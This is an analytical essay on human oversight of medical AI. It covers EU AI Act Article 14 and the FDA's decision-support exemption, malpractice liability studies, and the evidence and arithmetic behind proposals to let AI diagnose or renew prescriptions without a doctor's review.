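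The law's text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers (the companies that develop the systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks and its degree of autonomy. The provider can build them into the software or specify them for the deployer (here, the hospital) to carry out. The article's fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do.

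| The overseer must be able to | In the thyroid case, the doctor |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults | knows whether the tool often mistakes cysts for tumours |
| Remain aware of automation bias | knows that the flag may sway their own reading |
| Interpret the output correctly | knows what chance of cancer "highly suspicious" stands for |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | can record a cyst and order no biopsy |
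| Intervene, or stop the system safely | can switch the tool off if it starts flagging every nodule |

The rule in the fourth row gives the doctor much of the power needed for final authority. But Article 14 does not require anyone to review every output. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies the Act to software that rules out prostate cancer on some scans on its own and sends uncertain ones to radiologists. On that reading, a system can comply if users can override its decisions and pass cases to a radiologist.

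The Act's duty on automation bias is especially modest. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), two legal scholars, describe it as requiring providers to enable awareness of the bias. A warning in the manual and a short training session might be enough to meet it. The physicians in the Lahore trial had 20 hours of training on language models, and errors planted in ChatGPT's output still misled them.

Article 14 also doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how authorities could check compliance, including through extensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can only confirm that the thyroid tool has an override button. To test whether endocrinologists catch the tool's errors, the provider could show them 50 old scans, ten of them with wrong outputs, and count how many of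 the ten they reject. This would be expensive, and someone would have to choose a pass mark.

The last paragraph of Article 14 is stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Legislators evidently thought one reviewer was too few for some decisions, but they did not extend the rule to diagnosis, where it would require something like the double reading that breast screening programmes struggle to staff.

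### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties for such products by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

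A system already on the market by that date has to comply with those duties only if its design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy the thyroid tool in 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 ever applying. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which of the Act's duties it can limit because device law already provides equal protection. Article 14 is one of the duties it could consider. However, according to the prostate case study, the Medical Devices Regulation has no specific requirement for human oversight, so the Commission would probably struggle to justify limiting Article 14 unless device law changes.

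Device law may well change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements, while keeping the power to add specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. When committees of the European Parliament considered a similar change, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful obligations. In May 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to keep medical devices within the Act's full scope, as Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports. The trade association MedTech Europe considers parallel requirements under two laws a problem and now hopes to resolve it in the revision of device law. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) also expects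 the dispute to move there.

For now, hospitals have a weaker duty to take measures that support their staff's knowledge of AI. The 2026 amendments make clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### The American exemption

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not review it before sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which software qualifies. It dates from 29 January, replaced a version only three weeks older, and is not binding. As the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) sets out, exempt software must meet four criteria:

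1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

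Under the third criterion, the FDA expects software to offer options. However, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the intended patients, the data the software needs, how developers built it and how well it did in testing. The output should also point out anything missing or unusual in the patient's data. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when doctors are in a hurry, because they have no time to consider other information, so software for time-critical decisions fails this criterion. For example, a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from routine data can go unregulated, but one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours can't. The law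 firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

The thyroid tool fails the first criterion because it analyses an ultrasound image, so it is a device however well it explains its results. If the hospital instead bought software that uses the doctor's written report and the patient's blood results to suggest follow-up based on guidelines, that software could be exempt. It may remind a doctor of a forgotten guideline. But it doesn't have the image, so if the doctor misread the scan and wrote "benign cyst", the software can't detect the mistake.

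The fourth criterion makes sense for simple software. If a program recommends a lower dose because of a kidney test, and shows the test result and the guideline, a doctor can check the reasoning in a minute. The criterion is less convincing for a model trained on millions of records, because a description of the training data doesn't explain its prediction for one patient.

The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to enable, not how well doctors perform with it. The FDA says only that developers may sometimes need usability testing. The heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment and the citations in the CORA study gave clinicians something to review, but the review often failed. Such failures matter more with exempt software because the FDA has not checked its accuracy first.

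### What a doctor risks by following or overriding

Neither of these rules settles who pays when a patient is harmed. A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which traditionally meant what other physicians customarily do. Some American courts now ask instead what a reasonable physician would have done. In the US, lay jurors usually decide whether the doctor met the standard after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, judges rely heavily on independent experts whom the court appoints.

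Few legal cases have involved medical AI, so the law is uncertain. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that physicians and hospitals currently carry the liability. Contracts can also shift some of that liability between hospitals and software companies before any case reaches court.

The doctor with the thyroid patient faces a greater legal risk from overriding the tool than from following it. In an invented example, doctors think 100 nodules are benign, the tool flags all of them, and 3 are cancers. If the doctors order a biopsy for everyone, 97 people go through a needle biopsy and an anxious wait for no benefit, but few of them will sue. If the doctors override every flag, 3 people get a late diagnosis, and each has a recorded warning to show a lawyer. Because unnecessary biopsies mostly harm patients while a missed cancer can also harm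 the doctor, a doctor may follow the tool even when watching the nodule for six months would be better for patients.

### Experiments with mock jurors

Legal scholars had warned that doctors could be punished for following unusual AI advice, because the law favours standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg), and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

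*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to German adults and 248 German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
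|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Participants therefore cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether the treatment was standard. This contradicts the scholars' warning, at least for these participants.

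Tacconelli and colleagues treat their American results as a successful replication, and the pattern is the same. But the AI's agreement now made a difference of 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. They had also worded the question differently and recruited through another company, so it is unclear whether attitudes have changed. Among the German physicians, the AI's agreement seemed to matter more for the unusual dose than for the standard one, though this difference could be due to chance.

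For the same dose, going against the AI did not improve the average rating in any group. However, participants gave ratings rather than verdicts, and they all judged the same cancer case without hearing from experts. The doctors in the story were also choosing a treatment, while the thyroid doctor disagrees with the software about what a scan shows.

Experiments on missed findings are closer to the thyroid case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, a radiologist overlooked a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it, although the radiologist's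 mistake was the same.

In the version where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Statistics on false alarms seem just as relevant when the AI was right, because a jury sees the one flag that the doctor should have followed but not the many that the doctor correctly dismissed.

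Blame also depended on whether the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second study by the same group, published in March 2026, in which 282 people judged the brain-bleed case. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

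This also gives hospitals a legal reason to have doctors record an opinion before they see the AI's. The thyroid doctor may benefit from having judged the nodule first. But a majority still blamed the radiologist after two readings. Nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI also misses the problem (AJMC, 2026).

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that these attitudes discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, which leads to extra scans and anxiety for patients. Under Article 14, overseers should be wary of relying too much on the software, but the fear of a lawsuit encourages them to over-rely on it.

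### The doctor as guarantor

Toro-Tobon argues that "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Clinicians who are already short of time must also find and correct the errors of complex systems, which makes them the "final guarantors" of those systems' safety. The tools also vary widely. Hospitals often develop risk scores locally and without regulation, and the chatbots in primary care are often general-purpose products that no device regulator has reviewed. The business professor Christopher Myers and two co-authors similarly complain of an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians, as reported in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

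*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) gives the fullest legal version of this argument. National bodies can check whether a tool works at all, and hospitals can check whether it works locally, but much of the remaining governance falls to the clinician in the room. Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks clinicians are poorly prepared for this and that giving physicians final responsibility no longer fits how modern medicine works. Michigan Law summarises the problem as clinicians often being unavailable, ineffective or both. Penda's clinics in Kenya, for instance, usually have no doctor to do the checking.

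Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in the *Lancet* that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) excerpts for a global health network. They call human oversight "symbolic reassurance" that fails for three reasons. AI can amplify existing inequities on a huge scale. A single, supposedly neutral reviewer tends not to notice harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning an output. They add that in poorer countries with very large patient loads, oversight that assumes someone is always available is unrealistic and may even increase risk.

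Even a careful, unprejudiced doctor may see too few cases to notice that a tool works less well for one group of patients. Suppose a tool for detecting thyroid cancer misses 10% of cancers in most patients but 20% in one ethnic group, and a doctor sees ten cancers a year in that group. The doctor should expect two misses a year instead of one, but even at the 10% rate, two or more misses would occur in about one year in four. A hospital network with thousands of cases could detect the difference.

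The criticism can be taken too far. An endocrinologist who can't inspect the algorithm can still check its output against the ultrasound image. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists rejected most of the software's strongest warnings and still found more cancers than radiologists working without AI. The critics' evidence supports giving developers and hospitals more responsibility, but it doesn't show that patients would be safer without the doctor's review.

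### Knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene

According to Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen agree that involving a clinician is not enough, and identify four conditions under which human judgement can protect patients. The clinician must understand the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and be able to intervene in practice. They want hospitals to plan for these conditions from the purchase of a system until its retirement, instead of depending on each doctor's vigilance.

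The two legal texts cover the four conditions unevenly.

| Condition | Article 14 | FDA's fourth criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Software should describe its data, methods and test results |
| Time | No specific requirement | Excludes time-critical software, but sets aside no time for other reviews |
| Authority | Overseers must be able to disregard or override the output | Assumes that the professional makes the decision |
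| Ability to intervene | Overseers must be able to reverse an output or stop the system | No specific requirement |

Time is the biggest gap, because a doctor with the authority to override a tool may not have the time to use that authority well. Suppose the thyroid tool flags eight nodules in a day that the doctor thinks are benign. If each takes six minutes to re-examine, explain to the patient and document, the doctor needs 48 minutes. If the clinic's schedule doesn't include them, the doctor can save time by ordering biopsies or by dismissing the flags without another look.

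*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review of AI in the treatment of digestive diseases, lists similar conditions and adds that the clinician must be able to work safely when the system is unavailable. Deskilling would make that harder. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says institutions should specify who reviews an output, when, with what information, and how they document the review. Otherwise, it warns, a nominal human check may satisfy procedure without changing the algorithm's influence.

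The four conditions seem necessary for good oversight, but they may not be enough. Penda's officers had the authority and the practical ability to act on red alerts but still rejected many good ones. In Jabbour's experiment, the biased model misled clinicians even though they had no crowded waiting room to deal with. A hospital should therefore also measure how well its doctors tell right outputs from wrong ones.

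### Duties for developers and hospitals

The gastroenterology review also proposes a division of duties. Developers should define the tool's intended use, document its limits and validate each update. Healthcare organisations should test it locally, train staff, monitor results and respond to incidents. Clinicians should interpret the output for the patient in front of them. The reason is that an endoscopist can't inspect the training data, change an update, or notice on their own that a model has become less accurate as the mix of patients changes.

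Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts the design duties on providers. The compliance guide *The EU AI Act* explains that Article 26(2) requires hospitals to appoint qualified people to supervise each high-risk system and to give them the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. The amendments that let the Commission limit some of the providers' duties don't apply to this hospital duty. In the US, the FDA regulates the thyroid tool as a device. If the hospital uses the exempt text-based software, device law doesn't require the developer to monitor it, so that work falls to the hospital unless a contract assigns it to someone else.

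*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes how hospitals can monitor AI tools. A hospital can first run a tool without showing its outputs to doctors, and compare those outputs with what happens to patients. Once doctors can see the outputs, the hospital can record which ones they accept, edit or override. For tools that act without prior review, staff can examine a selection of actions soon afterwards.

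The record of overrides is useful only if someone follows up the patients. Suppose 20 doctors at a hospital each override the thyroid tool 20 times in a year, and 8 of the 400 nodules turn out to be cancer. About two in three doctors will have had no cancers among their overrides, so most will conclude that their judgement is excellent. The hospital can see that the overall rate is 2%. If biopsies find cancer in 15% of the nodules whose flags doctors accepted, the doctors are probably choosing fairly well which flags to ignore. But the 2% is a minimum, because most of the overridden nodules never had a biopsy.

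Abulibdeh and colleagues propose going beyond monitoring by treating AI as one input among several in clinical decisions, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Moving liability would put more of the cost on those who choose the software, set its threshold and decide how many patients a doctor sees in a day. It could give a hospital a reason to schedule the missing 48 minutes. But a hospital that has to pay for missed cancers could also tell its doctors to biopsy every nodule the tool flags. Doctors would then be less free to disagree with the tool, although they would have less to fear from lawsuits.

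## The proposal to let AI decide without a doctor

In August 2026, *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which proposes letting AI make some decisions without a doctor's review. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They reject the view that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care while AI alone becomes medicine's "economy class". Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI, so both could profit if health systems took their advice.

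Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors may lose skills by relying on it.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, it is also better than the two together, because doctors' corrections make its results worse.
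4. So for these tasks, AI alone is likely to give the best care.

The proposal excludes surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures. It also excludes radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The third premise matters most because, without it, a doctor using an excellent model might still be better than the model alone.

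### How well AI diagnoses

Two months after the essay, *Science* published Microsoft's study of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which supports the first premise. Most written cases present all the findings at once, but this study required the diagnostician to ask for them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes how the doctor or the AI requests each answer and test result step by step, and chooses when to stop and name a diagnosis. MAI-DxO uses several AI agents that act as a panel of physicians and challenge one another's conclusions.

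| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency patients who were admitted to hospital | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians in the table could use reference materials. Without them, physicians were right in 22% of the hard cases, and the headline *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) is based on that figure. The tool was 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with references. Emanuel and his co-authors relied on an earlier test of 56 cases, in which doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

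A generalist working alone is still a weak comparison for the AI on the hard cases, which would normally go to specialists or a team. The emergency cases are closer to what generalists see, and the AI scored 33 points higher than they did on those. But every patient in that set was ill enough to be admitted, so the result doesn't show how well the AI would recognise the many people who can safely go home.

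Most of the score seems to come from the underlying language model. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with a simple prompt and no panel, was right in 78.9% of the hard cases. The panel added about four points and cut the cost of tests by about $3,000 per case, but it made almost no difference on the emergency cases.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used the real records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. They gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians the text available at three points in each visit. Two other physicians graded the resulting lists of diagnoses without being told who had written them, and could rarely tell whether a list came from the model or a physician. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

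| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment on arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was correct for nine more patients than the better physician, and at admission for two more. Its advantage was largest at triage, when the least information was available. The study compared o1 with only two physicians, so it can't show how o1 compares with emergency doctors in general.

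In the other experiments, Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, an earlier version, on written cases. On five cases about treatment decisions, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using ordinary resources and 41% for physicians using GPT-4. It was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but the published version drops "superhuman". In the published version, Brodeur and colleagues also note that the model and the physicians worked from text alone, while a doctor in the room can see how distressed a patient is.

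The evidence on the other tasks is thinner. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists some of the studies behind the essay. In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges approved of the history-taking by Google's AMIE system 85% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. In a randomised trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while those with standard care took more than 56. The difference is impressive, but adjusting one drug towards a measurable target is a much narrower task than managing a patient with diabetes, heart failure and depression.

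The first premise is therefore well supported for diagnosis from text, and plausible for the rest. Some studies since 2024 have still found that doctors do as well as AI or better, for example on atypical cases. The essay discounts a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. This is reasonable, because an older model's failure to outperform doctors is weak evidence of how a newer one would perform.

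### Will the gap widen?

The models have clearly improved. On 70 hard cases, GPT-4 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one 72.9% of the time, and o1-preview did so 88.6% of the time. But according to Begeek, the newer GPT-5.5 scored only about 72% on Microsoft's hard cases with a simple prompt, below GPT-5, and reached almost 87% only with the panel. A hospital therefore can't assume that each update will be better at the task it uses the model for.

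Vinay Prasad, a physician who considers the essay's central claim entirely possible, points to AI's success in proving mathematical results that no human had managed to prove. This is a good reason to expect further gains in reasoning. But a medical model's mistakes are harder to find and correct, because a wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed for years, while mathematicians can check a proof line by line.

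The evidence for the other half of the premise, that doctors will get worse, is much weaker, since the colonoscopy studies disagree about deskilling. But the argument doesn't really depend on this claim, because a model that keeps improving will still overtake doctors if they only stay as good as they are.

### Do doctors make a better model worse?

Emanuel and his co-authors base the third premise on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. At least 20 of the experiments were medical. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was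 better.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor that adds new studies automatically, reports an average loss of 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52), so the finding has not weakened as models have improved.

Part of the loss may come from comparing the combination with whichever scored higher, the person or the model. Suppose both are truly 80% accurate, and an experiment measures each with a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two scores will average 81.7% by chance alone. A combination that is also 80% accurate would then seem to lose 1.7 points, even though it is as accurate as either one alone. This can't easily explain large losses where the AI is far ahead, but it makes small losses hard to interpret.

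The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and found that most never told participants whether their answers had been right. Combinations of a person and an AI did somewhat better when participants got this feedback. They tended to beat the better of the person or the AI working alone when participants got both feedback and explanations, but tended to do worse than that with explanations only. These comparisons are between different experiments, so they don't prove that feedback caused the improvement. Still, they suggest that a hospital should try telling its doctors how their overrides turned out before it stops them from overriding the AI.

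The medical evidence supports the premise less than the essay's wording implies. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone, which is different from finding that they did worse. The randomised trial of AI-first and doctor-first diagnosis had a similar result. The essay's starkest medical example is the 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone far outscored doctors who could use it. The model's age matters more in this case, because doctors may respond differently to a system with a better record.

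### When an override helps

Emanuel gives a simple reason for the third premise in an interview that Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. If an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who changes its answer is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of its errors that the doctor puts right, and h the share of its correct answers that the doctor makes wrong. Then:

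change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × h

A doctor's review raises accuracy only if f / h is greater than a / (1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy, f is the chance that the doctor fixes a wrong answer, and h is the chance that the doctor spoils a right one. If the model is 95% accurate, the doctor must be more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as a fix only if the doctor replaces it with the right one.

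Suppose the 95% accurate model assesses 1,000 patients and gets 950 right and 50 wrong. A doctor then reviews every case, corrects 40% of the errors (20 patients) and wrongly changes 2% of the correct answers (19 patients). Accuracy rises from 95.0% to 95.1%, a net gain of one correct answer from 1,000 reviews. If the doctor instead wrongly changes 4% of the correct answers (38 patients), accuracy falls to 93.2%.

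The table applies the first doctor's rates to other models, again for 1,000 patients.

| Model's accuracy | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 16 | +64 |
| 95% | 20 | 19 | +1 |
| 99% | 4 | 20 | −16 |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 20 | −20 |

In the CORA study of dermatology questions, f was 34% and h was 10%. CORA was wrong on 92 of the 736 answers, and the physicians were right on 31 of those. It was right on the other 644, and the physicians still ended up wrong on 67. At those rates, review would have helped only if CORA had been less than about 76% accurate.

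The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on doctors overriding the model just as often after it improves. A doctor who knows that a model is nearly always right may override it much less. Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from software even when it is more accurate, is a reason to doubt that doctors would do so. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies find such aversion, and that it is strongest among experts. The clinical officers in Kenya rejected far more good alerts than bad ones.

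Even so, instead of removing the doctor, a hospital could let an override take effect only when a second doctor agrees. Suppose the second doctor confirms 70% of the good overrides and 30% of the bad ones. With the 95% accurate model, the two doctors would fix 14 errors and introduce 6, for a net gain of 8 instead of 1, and the second doctor would review only about 40 cases. With the 99% accurate model, they would fix 3 and introduce 6, so the review would still do slightly more harm than good. The third premise therefore holds for extremely accurate models, but not for every model that is better than a doctor.

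### Outcomes and rare disasters

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji objects that the studies mostly measure steps in care, such as making a diagnosis or following a guideline, often with simulated patients. Hospitals have learned over decades that improving such steps doesn't necessarily make patients better. His example is the Kenyan trial, in which clinicians' notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

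The general point is right, but the Kenyan trial tested a tool that clinicians could ignore, so it provides no direct evidence about AI working alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reaches the same general conclusion as Ranji from a table of recent comparisons. It finds that AI often matches or beats doctors, but mostly on simulated cases, which can't establish that AI is safe in real care.

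Emanuel accepts that AI needs testing with real patients and says that the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment prevents such testing. Some testing is possible without new rules, however. In a study planned with Boston's Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, patients will talk to MAI-DxO while also receiving their normal care, and researchers will compare its assessments with the physicians', according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The study should show whether MAI-DxO remains accurate with real patients, but it can't show whether they would recover as well if MAI-DxO were in charge, because physicians will still be treating them.

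Average accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. In the row for the 99% accurate model, the doctor fixes 4 errors and introduces 20, but the review would still reduce total harm if the fixed errors were on average more than five times as harmful as the introduced ones. This might happen if the doctor catches heart attacks that the model missed and mostly adds unnecessary blood tests. The errors the doctor introduces could just as easily be the more harmful ones.

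Current studies are far too small to show whether AI is safe enough to decide without a doctor. Microsoft's two sets together contain 629 cases. Even if MAI-DxO had made no catastrophic errors in them, its true rate could still be almost 1 in 200. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 cases without a catastrophic error. Doctors make catastrophic errors too, and Emanuel points out that nobody knows how often they misdiagnose patients. A hospital would need to know both the AI's error rate and the doctors' before removing a doctor from a decision.

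### Values, consent and someone to answer for it

A model's accuracy can be measured only where there is a right answer, and some medical decisions don't have one. A 79-year-old woman with a slow-growing cancer may prefer to put off surgery because she looks after her husband. A model that recommends the operation with the best survival would be scored as correct and still give her the wrong plan. The American Medical Association's August framework, which Southwick quotes, makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's "preferences, and goals".

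This is a good reason for someone to ask the woman what she wants, but a weaker reason to let that person change a diagnosis. A chatbot can also ask about her husband, which a doctor with only ten minutes may not do. The essay's five tasks don't include choosing between a patient's goals, so a clinic could let AI make the diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to the woman and her doctor. She would also need to know that no doctor had checked the diagnosis, and have a way to ask for one.

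Emanuel concedes that nobody has settled who is responsible when autonomous AI makes a mistake, and he expects the public to forgive a death caused by a machine less readily than one caused by a person. The company or the hospital could accept legal liability and compensate the family. This would provide some accountability, perhaps more than having a doctor sign off on the output without time to read it. But patients who want a particular person to explain the decision would not have anyone to ask.

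### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Autonomous AI already makes some medical decisions, though much narrower ones than those discussed in the essay. People with diabetes need regular eye checks because the disease can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and treatment works best before they notice any loss of sight. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to check for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

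Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes the system, and his colleagues tested it on 900 people at ten American primary care sites. It detected 87.2% of those with more than mild damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. At those rates, if 100 out of 1,000 patients had such damage, the system would detect 87 of them, miss 13 and send 84 others to a specialist unnecessarily.

The safeguards mostly limit what the software may decide. It checks only for retinal damage, in adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with it, and gives no result if the photographs are too poor. It doesn't treat anyone. A specialist examines the patients it refers, so false alarms get corrected, but no doctor sees the 13 it misses. Their main protection is the next year's test. Relying on that is reasonable because the damage usually develops slowly, but it would be reckless to wait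 that long with chest pain.

This system could find more cases than eye specialists do even if it is less accurate, because many patients never see a specialist. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, published in 2024, all of those offered the autonomous test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. If a specialist caught every case of damage but only 22% of patients turned up, 22 of every 100 cases would be found. Software that tested everyone and caught 87% of cases would find 87. Many more people may benefit from AI where there is no doctor than from letting it decide alone where a doctor's corrections make its answers worse.

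### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is using a similar argument for a riskier decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the state's pilot scheme, the first of its kind in the country, lets a chatbot renew prescriptions with no doctor involved. A company called Doctronic runs the pilot. The Associated Press reports in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

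When the pilot began in January 2026, it covered about 190 common medicines. It excluded injections and drugs for pain or attention deficit disorder, and the chatbot was supposed to pass uncertain cases to a physician. A doctor had already chosen each medicine, so the AI decided only whether the patient should continue taking it. Physicians were also to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could act alone in that class.

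That last safeguard would catch a system that is often wrong but could miss one that is occasionally dangerous. If 1 renewal in 500 were unsafe, there would be about a 61% chance that physicians checking 250 would find no unsafe ones. Even if they found none, the result would be compatible with an unsafe rate of 1.2%. The checks would also need to continue after the first 250, because an update could change how the chatbot behaves.

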